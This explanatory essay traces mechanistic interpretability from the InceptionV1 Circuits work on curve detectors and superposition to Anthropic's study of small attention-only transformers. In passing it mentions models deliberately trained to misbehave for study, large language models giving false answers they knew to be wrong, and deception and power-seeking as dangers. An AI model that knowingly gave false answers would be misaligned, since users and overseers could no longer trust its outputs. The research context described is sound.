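# From InceptionV1 to Language Models: Studying One Neural Network in Depth

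## What does it mean to study one neural network in depth?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its weights and activations. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a project that ran between 2018 and 2021, in which a small group of researchers, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, tried to understand one image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. Many of them then applied the same close study to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. A researcher who knows one network thoroughly can check claims about it that would otherwise stay vague, but what holds in that network may not hold in any other.

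### Neurons, features and circuits

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a neural network that Google published in 2014. It takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Like other neural networks, it consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers produced by neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. This output is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

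InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron repeats the same calculation, with the same weights, at every position in the image. For neuron j at position (x, y) the calculation is

a_j(x, y) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_(u,v) W_ij(u, v) · a_i(x + u, y + v))

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, b_j is a constant, and W_ij(u, v) is the weight on neuron i at an offset (u, v) from the centre. If the offsets cover a five-by-five patch, the weights between two neurons form a grid of 25 numbers, which a person can view as a tiny picture.

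The repetition also leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. Chris Olah, who began tracing InceptionV1's neurons through their weights in 2018, pointed out in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that sharing weights across positions often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

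A training program sets a network's weights by running the network on labelled photographs and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the right label scores a little higher. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network contains millions of weights. They conclude that such a network is dramatically easier to understand through its code than through what its neurons respond to or how they connect. They may well be right that the code is easier to understand, but much the same training code can produce a network that sorts dogs or one that sorts X-rays, and the code doesn't show how the finished network recognises a car.

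The InceptionV1 researchers had an explanation of how the network recognises a car. Neuron 447 in layer 4c, written 4c:447, responds to cars. It takes input from neurons in the previous layer, including one that responds to wheels and another that responds to car windows. Anyone looking at the grids of weights between these neurons can see that wheels excite the car neuron when they appear in the lower part of its patch, and windows when they appear in the upper part.

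A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. Mathematically, it is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations of a layer's n neurons form a vector with n entries, and a feature corresponds to a weighted combination of those entries. The simplest combination is a single neuron, which is how the network represents wheels, windows and cars in this case. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, so the wheel, window and car neurons and the weights between them make up a small circuit.

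In the next layer, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found the car signal spread over a number of neurons that mostly respond to something else, particularly dogs, where one would expect another car neuron. They called this superposition. The word now means representing more features than a layer has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

A layer with only two neurons can represent three features. Suppose a spaniel makes the first neuron fire at strength 1, a terrier makes the second fire at strength 1, and a car makes both fire at strength 1. A later neuron that adds the two activations and subtracts 1 will output 1 for a car and 0 for either dog alone. Another later neuron that subtracts the second activation from the first, and outputs 0 if the result is negative, will output 1 for the spaniel and 0 for the terrier and the car. The scheme fails when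 a spaniel and a terrier appear in the same place, because together they produce the same activations as a car.

So the scheme depends on features that rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues thought that cars and dogs appear together rarely enough for later layers to recover the dog signal. They suspected that using one neuron for several features frees other neurons for more important tasks. Geometry also helps, because an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

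Superposition makes it hard to understand a network by inspecting neurons one at a time. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team checked whether the three had some subtle property in common, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. The car circuit suggested where such neurons come from. Layer 4c has a clean car neuron, and the network mixes cars with dogs only after that layer.

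### Ten thousand neurons, one at a time

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as the opening essay of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. Most interpretability research at the time aimed at a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues asked what people would learn if they treated single neurons, and even single weights, as worth investigating seriously, and spent thousands of hours tracing them. InceptionV1 suited the experiment because it has roughly 10,000 neurons, which is a lot but still few enough for a group of people to get through.

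This work was modeled on reverse engineering. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compared a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its machine instructions. Someone reverse engineering such a program has to work out what each stored value represents before they can understand the instructions. Neurons correspond to those stored values. A weight of 0.3 between a wheel neuron and a car neuron is part of an explanation, but a reader would learn nothing from that weight if the two neurons were unidentified. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, accordingly divided the job into two "not at all easy steps": understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them.

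Olah estimated that the team then understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The team had spent months on a few neurons but only minutes on many others. Olah also challenged the field to understand one neural network fully, however much work that took. He said that no one understood any non-trivial network, and that fully understanding just one would change how people talked about all the rest. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate because so much work had already gone into it. Olah left open what "fully" would mean.

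In April 2020, OpenAI released *Microscope*, a public website with pictures of what excites every neuron in every significant layer of several well-known vision networks. Two of them, AlexNet and InceptionV1, had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and 2014, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. OpenAI called these networks "model organisms", a biology term for non-human species, such as the mouse, that researchers study closely in the hope of learning about other species. AI safety researchers have since used the phrase differently, for models that they deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, as AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) explains.

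In one respect a network is a better model organism than a mouse, because everyone who downloads InceptionV1 gets the same weights. Two mice have different neurons, so a neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in a colleague's mouse can't examine it, and the colleague will soon lose access too, because probes come out and animals die. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah described a shared web of thousands of "footholds", neurons that the collaborators knew fairly well and could start from when they explored something new. When a colleague at another institution posted on Twitter an image made with the network, Olah could recognise by eye which neurons had been used to make it. OpenAI mentioned five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation, so people still had to take some care. Microscope gave every neuron a web address partly for that reason, and partly so that a reader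 who doubted a claim about 4c:447 could look at the neuron within seconds.

These practical advantages would hold for any network that enough people agreed to study. Biologists also expect findings in a model organism, such as a fly or a mouse, to carry over to other animals. Researchers need separate evidence to show whether findings in InceptionV1 carry over to other networks, and they first need to know how firmly they can establish a finding in InceptionV1 itself.

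### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The most thorough work in the thread went into a family of ten neurons in layer 3b, fairly early in the network. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The team chose them partly because they bore on a dispute about what networks detect. Nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many people doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and some sceptics thought that image classifiers relied almost entirely on texture. Curve detectors fall between these two kinds of detector. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can produce as many test images as needed.

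Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

1. Feature visualization. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly. The result is reliably a curve. Since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, this is evidence of a cause and not only of a correlation.
2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
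3. Synthetic examples. The team drew curves with many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near their preferred orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning. If one takes a photograph that excites one detector and rotates it, that detector gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.
5. Feature implementation. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves.
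6. Feature use. The neurons that read from the curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded three-dimensional shapes.
7. A handwritten circuit. Researchers who set the weights by hand, following their own account of the method, get neurons that behave much like the originals.

Neuroscientists who study vision have long used dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves. They mostly cannot argue from the weights, because even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong those connections are. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the thread for the Alignment Newsletter, often felt convinced after three distinct sources of evidence and then found three more in the thread.

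The main limit the team acknowledged is that a neuron might still respond rarely or weakly to some other stimulus. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, to check how often the most closely studied of the ten neurons fired for something other than a curve. When it fired strongly, the stimulus was almost always a curve, but weak firing, which is far more common, was harder to judge. The family was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported curve features at orientations for which no single neuron exists.

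The argument from implementation sets this kind of research apart. For example, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector in layer 3a to a full curve detector in layer 3b that responds most strongly to the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron responds to, with small negative weights or zeros around it. By the formula above, the later neuron's activation rises for each point along the arc where the early detector fires, that is, where a short piece of curve runs in the right direction. The early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the arc, so pieces of curve that bend the wrong way lower the later neuron's activation. The whole rule is to add, at every point along the arc, the evidence for a curve tangent to it and subtract the evidence for a curve that bends the other way.

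The same rule holds in earlier layers, where the positive weights at each step run along the tangent of the shape being detected. The first layer contains Gabor filters, neurons that respond to an edge at a particular angle. These combine into rough line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn combine into the full curve detectors. When the preferred orientation turns, the pattern of weights turns with it, a property the team called equivariance. A reader who understands the circuit for one orientation can therefore understand the others with little extra work. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah estimated that this reduces the effort by about a factor of 50.

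Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by building the circuit themselves. They wrote a short Python program that used the rule to set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the original values. The artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. They were less robust to colour and texture, so the rule leaves out something that the trained network has. Still, this is hard evidence of a kind interpretability research seldom offers, because a wrong account of the method would very likely have produced neurons that fail to detect curves. However, the exercise can't show that the original neurons contain nothing else.

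Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights, but every neuron also has a long tail of small ones that nobody had time to examine. They did not know how much of the explanation lay in these small weights, though they thought polysemantic neurons gave some reason to suspect it was a good deal.

Their method also involved an approximation. To relate neurons two or more steps apart, they multiplied the intervening weights together and left out the rule that turns negative totals into zero. This usually does little harm, but they described a case where it is badly misleading. InceptionV1 has high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. Neurons for object boundaries take input from these detectors in both directions, with detail on the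 left or on the right. Fine detail strongly influences the boundary neurons, sometimes exciting them and sometimes inhibiting them, but the two directions cancel when the weights are multiplied, so it appears to have no influence.

The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Its members thought they could see the basic function of most neurons at a glance, and that only studying a neuron fully was slow. That is plausible for curves but much less so for a neuron like 4e:55.

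### The case for treating a network as a specimen

Olah and colleagues used three claims to argue that months of work on ten neurons was worthwhile. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third, a hypothesis they called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues described all three as speculative, but thought a bold claim that may fail was more useful than a cautious one. They compared their claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have lasted, while the other, on how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong.

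Olah and colleagues also had to say how to judge such work, because the field had no agreed standard. Some machine-learning researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, while researchers who study how people use computers preferred experiments with users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, but a method can be useful without revealing anything true about the network. Olah and colleagues proposed the standard of the natural sciences, which meant studying the network as a biologist studies an organism and making claims about it that an experiment could prove wrong.

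Claims about a small circuit are specific enough to test, unlike claims about a whole network. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing it will do. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for animal heads that face left and heads that face right. When Olah and his collaborators removed a detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right, as predicted.

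Statements of this kind are much narrower than what people usually want to know, which is what a model will do and why. Olah and colleagues suggested that, with enough effort, one could break a statement about behaviour down into statements about circuits. In 2020 this was a hope. They had done it for pieces of one network, and the pieces they knew best were near the input, where neurons are simplest. They answered critics who found the work too qualitative by pointing out that Robert Hooke's first drawings of cells were also qualitative.

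A biologist who describes a cell assumes that other organisms have cells too. Without a similar assumption about neural networks, even a perfect account of InceptionV1 would apply only to InceptionV1. The evidence for that assumption was thin. The authors showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also seen these features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of places, and in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch. They called this evidence "anecdotal", which was fair because it covered only a couple of low-level features, all in networks that classify photographs.

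Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations rise and fall together, but Olah and colleagues did not think this was enough to show that the networks had learned the same features. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies are different features, but they fire on many of the same photographs. A proper test would be to characterise a feature carefully in several networks, then check whether the same pattern of weights builds it in each.

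*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the thread, provided part of such a test. It reported these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, as in InceptionV1, the detectors combined the same two components, one for fine detail and one for coarse. This match in both feature and circuit is more impressive than it would be for edges, because few people would have guessed that high-low frequency detectors existed. The evidence still covered only one family of neurons in early vision, and systematic tests of universality came later.

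Olah and colleagues thought their programme would have to change, though not collapse, if universality proved false. They compared this to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different parts. Biologists there might give up on cells in general and study only the few species that mattered most to them. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on one network after another. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models especially important to society and "hope they stop changing every year". If the truth is in between, some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn others again for each model. InceptionV1 would have been an odd choice for a model important to society, because it was already six years old and the people studying it valued it mostly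 for what it might reveal about other networks.

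## Why did this kind of vision research largely stop after 2021?

The Circuits thread ended without an announcement. Its last two articles came out in April 2021, but its page on Distill still includes the line "Expect more articles on this topic". The page also describes the first article on curve detectors as the first of three, but lists only two.

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with some colleagues to start Anthropic, an AI company that works on the safety of large models. Five of the vision thread's nine articles appeared after that, between late January and April 2021. On 2 July, Distill (2021) announced in *Distill Hiatus* that the journal would pause for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. In December, Anthropic published its first paper on transformers, the architecture of modern language models, in a new series called the *Transformer Circuits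 Thread*. The series credits the vision thread as its inspiration and dates it March 2020 to April 2021.

The many articles published in early 2021 probably make the project look more active than it was. In *Curve Circuits*, published on 30 January, Cammarata and colleagues mentioned that they had done much of the research on curve neurons before deciding to split it into separate papers. At least some of the late articles therefore reported older work, and the research itself may have wound down well before April.

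The team still had plenty to study. Olah and colleagues had written at the outset that they had only begun to explore a single vision model, and Olah estimated that they understood fewer than a third of its neurons well. The last two articles introduced new topics. InceptionV1 splits some of its layers into parallel branches, and Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Branch Specialization* that related neurons gather in the same branch. They compared most of the earlier articles to the study of tiny veins and asked whether networks also have something like organs.

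The other article, *Weight Banding* by Petrov and colleagues, was about horizontal stripes in the weights of the final convolutional layer. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item from that April, the stripes appear in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet. AlexNet also lacks global average pooling, which averages each neuron's activations over the whole image and so discards information about position. Petrov and colleagues guessed that the other networks learn the stripes to preserve information about vertical position.

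Neel Nanda, who works on language models, listed more unfinished projects in *200 COP in MI* (2023), a catalogue of open problems. Nanda suggested hand-coding curve detectors that also handle colour, hand-coding another circuit from early vision, and looking for families of related neurons in the late layers, like the left-facing and right-facing dog detectors.

### A small team and a new company

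Very few people ever did this work. Distill credits nine participants in the thread, although the open Slack workspace where they discussed it had more than 600 members in January 2021. Because the project was so small, it depended heavily on what Olah, its leader, did next.

At least one other participant ended up at Anthropic. Shan Carter and Olah are both credited on the interpretability team's priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah's departure from OpenAI didn't halt publication at once, since Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Schubert and Voss were all still co-authors on the thread's final articles several months later, in spring 2021. No further articles followed.

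Olah described the switch in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Many people already studied the insides of language models, but they mostly worked from the top down, picking a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun, and testing whether they could predict it from the activations at some layer. Olah wanted to start with the parts and work up, as with InceptionV1. Olah had worked on language models only briefly by then and felt like an amateur, but had found it "quite easy" to reverse engineer a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning, the ability to pick up a task from the text at hand.

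Olah's explanation of why this mattered was mostly about model size. Olah argued, roughly, that companies will keep building larger models whatever any one lab does, and that large models have problems small ones don't. For example, some of the largest language models gave false answers to questions when they could demonstrably give the true ones, whereas small models have so much trouble producing coherent text that nobody could observe this in them. Much of the most valuable safety research therefore has to use large models. By Olah's estimate, people who wait for somebody else's model to become available work one to three years behind, with academics closer to three. Olah concluded that safety researchers should work where the large models are being trained.

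Olah sympathised with the worry that another lab training large models would speed up an already dangerous race, but thought the extra acceleration would be small if the lab behaved carefully, and that the gain to safety research would be much larger. Olah added that even someone who wanted a moratorium on large models would need compelling evidence of danger, and could only get it by studying those models.

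This argument counts against studying InceptionV1, which was small and seven years old, but not against studying vision models in general. A large vision model would have met the same standard, and Olah cited the team's recent study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, as research that had needed access to a state-of-the-art model. But the largest models were mostly language models. In the interview, Olah said the largest had hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000. Olah named this gap, a factor of millions, as the biggest worry about the whole approach.

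Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the choice more directly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He dates the vision era from 2014 to 2020 and writes that the founders made interpretability central to the new company and "crucially, focused it on LLM's", meaning large language models. He calls language an "emerging area" at the time but doesn't explain why the company chose it over images. The essay's list of dangers suggests a reason, since it includes deception, power-seeking and helping people to build weapons, which are not concerns with an image classifier. This is an inference from an essay written four years later, and Amodei warns that the history in it is coloured by personal experience.

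Nanda likewise said that most of the field had come to focus on language models because they seemed far more likely than image models to be a core part of transformative AI. Nanda guessed that additional effort should usually go to language too, but conceded that predictions about which architectures will matter are "hard and very suspect".

Olah and colleagues had said that if universality proved mostly false, they could still study a few models that mattered to society. The move to language models looks a lot like that fallback, but it probably wasn't a rejection of universality, because Olah was more enthusiastic about the idea in the interview than in 2020.

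### Neurons with several meanings

Polysemantic neurons were the main technical reason this research largely stopped. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton called them a "roadblock" for the original project.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah described a worse problem than a neuron with five meanings: a feature might be present only faintly in every neuron. Suppose a layer has 400 neurons and spreads one feature equally over all of them. If the feature's direction has length 1, its component along each neuron is only 1/√400, or 0.05. Someone who inspected all 400 neurons one at a time could easily miss the feature, since it would account for very little of what any one of them does.

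This may well explain why nobody finished InceptionV1, but it doesn't explain the move to language well, because language models have the same problem more severely. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) reported seeing far more superposition in transformers than in vision models, and thought the field's usefulness for safety would "rise or fall" on solving it. Amodei recalls that the Anthropic team soon found some language neurons with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority mixed unrelated words and concepts, which blocked progress for a while.

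In 2021 Olah didn't know whether polysemantic neurons would become rarer as models grew. A larger model has more neurons, but it also has more things worth representing. One could reasonably have hoped that large language models would have fewer polysemantic neurons, though Olah didn't give that as a reason for switching. Transformers also have attention heads, which vision networks like InceptionV1 lack. Researchers can study attention heads without first understanding the neurons, so they could make progress on language models while polysemantic neurons remained an unsolved problem.

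### The Distill hiatus

Distill closed because of problems with running a journal, which had little to do with neural networks. Its volunteer editors gave some early articles more than 50 hours of help with diagrams and writing. They mentored authors whose articles they then had to accept or reject. Critics complained that editors wrote too many of the articles, and the journal passed over several articles by editors that the editors thought valuable. The editors had also hoped that publication in a journal would make institutions take interactive articles seriously, but after four years they no longer believed it made much difference, and several of them were burnt out.

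The hiatus can't have caused the stop, because by 2 July the thread had already published nothing for almost three months. Distill also explicitly allowed existing threads to continue, and encouraged everyone else to publish on their own websites with its free template. Anthropic's researchers later published their transformer work on their own site in much the same interactive style, and anyone who wanted to write a tenth article about InceptionV1 could have done the same.

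Still, the closure probably did some harm. Two of the four people who drafted the notice, Olah and Cammarata, were also central to Circuits, so some of the burnt-out volunteers were also vision researchers. The closure may have hurt outsiders more. The thread's page had offered small projects to newcomers who asked on the Slack channel. When 80,000 Hours asked how people could get involved, Olah described the approach as a niche mostly concentrated around Distill and its Slack. With the journal closed and Olah working on language, newcomers had much less reason to start with images.

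### Vision research that continued

The joint effort to understand one image classifier ended, but other research on the insides of vision models continued. The first example was *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP that the same team published in March 2021. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Petrov, Michael* lists eight authors for it, seven of whom had also worked on the Circuits thread.

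The early layers of CLIP resembled those of other vision models, but the late layers contained neurons far more abstract than anything in InceptionV1. One neuron responds to the colour yellow, to the written word "yellow", and to the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to drawings and photographs of Spider-Man and to an image of the name. Olah compared these to neurons that neuroscientists had found in people, which respond to both the face and the name of a particular actress. But the CLIP study was mainly a survey of neurons. Nanda's list of open problems still included reverse engineering a circuit in CLIP to the standard of the curve work.

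Academic researchers went on to study a range of vision models. In June 2025, CVPR, a major computer vision conference, held a workshop on interpreting them, and CVF's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) lists eleven papers from it. Their subjects include Stable Diffusion, CLIP, ResNet18, vision transformers and medical imaging. One paper, by Matthew Bozoukov, returns to InceptionV1 and the branches that Voss and colleagues studied in 2021. Krojer (2026), in a talk to a research lab that February, presented work on the boundary between language and vision. This research continues, but it is spread over many models, and few researchers can build on each other's findings about individual neurons as the Circuits team could.

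Some of this research also belonged to another community. Joseph (2024), in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, noted that FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, had been developing its own version of interpretability for some time. Joseph was sceptical of prioritising language models over other kinds, and described FAIR as sharing that view. Researchers at FAIR in 2024 might not have agreed that vision research had stopped.

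### Tools built for language

Once most researchers had moved to language models, they wrote their software and courses for them. Nanda's TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and editing a model's activations, is designed around GPT-2-style models. Such tools came too late to cause the move, but they help explain why so few people returned to vision.

Meanwhile, the old vision tools became outdated. OpenAI's library for feature visualization depended on the first version of TensorFlow, which Nanda advised readers not to bother learning. A port called Lucent made the library available in PyTorch, the more popular framework. Gorton compared Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 with the original and found a slight difference in one normalisation layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour. Researchers who relied on that copy had therefore been studying a somewhat different network,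 even though the field valued InceptionV1 partly because everyone could study the same one.

Sonia Joseph (2024) observed in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that language interpretability already had strong concepts, many papers and a thriving community, and that research on other kinds of data lagged behind. To close this gap, Joseph, working with Nanda, announced a library called Prisma in March 2024. Prisma adapts TransformerLens to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. It came with nine tiny vision transformers for people to practise on. Joseph still advised newcomers to learn language interpretability first.

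One of Prisma's demonstrations uses the logit lens, a technique from language research. A researcher feeds the activations from an intermediate layer into the network's final classifier, skipping the layers in between, to see what it would predict at that point. Joseph did this for each patch of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. In the final layer, the classifier labelled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet, although the network had been trained to give only one label for each whole image. The early layers gave poor results. Joseph thought they might represent things along different directions from the final layer, in which case the technique would be misleading there.

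Other techniques transfer less easily. In most language models, each word can draw only on earlier words, so researchers can trace information in one direction. Patches in a standard vision transformer draw on one another in both directions. Researchers can also translate a language model's activations into its fixed vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, but images have no such vocabulary. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

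Causal experiments are also harder with images. A common method is to run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. With text, researchers can swap one name for another. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, attributes the neglect of models that handle images to the lack of good ways to corrupt an image for this purpose. Nanda likewise expected precisely controlled inputs to be much harder to create for images. This is difficult with photographs but less so with curves, which the Circuits team could draw to specification.

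### The 2024 debate over images

In the comments on the Prisma announcement, several readers argued about whether this research was worth doing. Joseph had called research beyond language "crucial" for safety, since future systems would also handle images and sound. One commenter found that odd, arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared the situation to fusion power, where many countries may eventually need plants but the main obstacle now is getting one to work at all. The commenter still thought some research on images was a reasonable way to diversify, and wanted a check that images posed no additional problems.

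This is a good argument against spreading a small field thinly, but a weaker one for choosing language, because a demonstration in vision would also show that the method can work. Preferring language requires the further claim that language models matter more, or are at least as easy to understand.

A second commenter doubted that language models are as easy to interpret as image models. An image generator is far smaller than a language model that does comparably impressive things, so there is less to interpret. Image tasks with a known right answer are also easier to find. For example, an image autoencoder compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, so its ideal output is the original picture. Nobody knows exactly what probability an ideal language model should give to each possible next word, so researchers can only judge roughly whether a component is helping.

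The same commenter suspected that language seems more transparent than it is. Researchers tend to start from a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and search for the circuit that handles it. A model may rely on many useful concepts that people have no word for, and the commenter made up the word "frobnoloid" to stand for them. With images, people notice far more structure than they can name, so they would have to learn to deal with unnamed concepts sooner. Joseph agreed, and suggested that language might be the special case, since its words already reflect categories that suit humans.

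The claim about nameless concepts is plausible, but nobody in the exchange had a result showing that such insights carry over from images to language. The claim also gives little support to work on InceptionV1. The commenter was thinking mainly of models that generate or reconstruct images, and acknowledged that a classifier trained on human labels will tend to have features with familiar names, like the floppy-ear detectors in the original Circuits work.

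## Why did the language work begin with tiny attention-only transformers?

Olah had argued that safety researchers should work on the largest language models, but the first transformers that Anthropic's team described in print had at most two layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that modern language models are so large and complex that the team had found it most fruitful to start with the simplest ones and work up. They hoped to find patterns that would also help with larger models.

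The Circuits team had studied an existing model, InceptionV1, which nobody had tried to make easy to understand. Nelson Elhage made the new models for the article, leaving out the parts that the team could explain least. The models learned from ordinary text but were useful only for study.

The aim was still to understand one network as completely as possible. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that the core of the field is whether researchers can take a single trained model and understand it, even if this takes a lot of work. They had a much better chance of fully understanding a model with one layer and twelve attention heads than they had with InceptionV1.

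### Leaving out the neurons

A language model takes a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. It then alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of attention heads, each of which computes which earlier positions in the text to read from and what to copy from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. At the end, the model turns each vector into about 50,000 scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model rates it to come next.

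Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They did this partly because attention heads raised problems that the vision research had never faced, and these were easier to study in isolation. They had also had much less success with MLP layers, and called this "a major weakness of our work".

The researchers had expected MLP neurons to be fairly easy to interpret. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which should encourage features to line up with single neurons. An MLP layer also has about four times as many neurons as its input vector has entries, which might reduce the need for one neuron to have several meanings. In practice, they struggled even to form hypotheses about what most neurons did. The exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short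 phrases with similar meanings.

Small networks can have this problem too. A later article in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes an attempt to understand networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Once a network had a hidden layer, its neurons seemed inscrutable, and the researchers eventually went back to language models. They suspected superposition, but also considered that small models might just be odd. I therefore think the 2021 models were readable more because they were attention-only than because they were tiny.

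Removing the MLP layers also simplified the mathematics. Researchers can't simply multiply the weights before an MLP neuron by the weights after it, because the neuron applies a nonlinear function in between. Without MLP layers, nearly everything left is matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues also ignored constant terms and layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector before it enters a layer, but they considered these changes superficial.

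### What had to change from the vision work

In InceptionV1, a researcher could pick a neuron and look for what made it fire. This approach is harder to apply to the residual stream, through which the layers of a transformer communicate. At each position, the stream is a running sum that starts as the token's own vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Its individual entries have no special status. One could rotate all the vectors, adjust every matrix that reads or writes them to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. This would not work in InceptionV1, because the rule that turns negative totals into zero applies to each neuron separately. On the blog Made of Bugs, Elhage described a transformer in code that treats the stream as an opaque object, because its individual dimensions should not be expected to mean anything.

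The residual stream is also crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP layers up to that point contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore avoided studying the stream directly. Because each layer only adds to it, they could multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to see how strongly the first influences the second, however many layers lie between them. Voss and colleagues had multiplied weights in much the same way in InceptionV1, where the result was an approximation that could badly mislead, but in a transformer it is exact apart from the rescaling.

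Attention heads were new too. In InceptionV1, a wheel neuron at a given offset always has the same influence on the car neuron, whereas the positions that an attention head reads from depend on the text. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that people generally understood heads as a way for a program to remember several words of input, but that even this was far from certain. Textbooks describe an attention layer as stacking its heads' outputs and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum of separate contributions, one from each head, so researchers can study the heads one at a time.

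Finally, the weights that determine where an attention head reads act on pairs of tokens, whereas a weight in InceptionV1 multiplies a single activation. For example, when the current token is "in", a head's attention score for an earlier "keep" depends on both words. Such a function is bilinear, and the vision researchers had seen something like it only in CLIP, where image and text interact.

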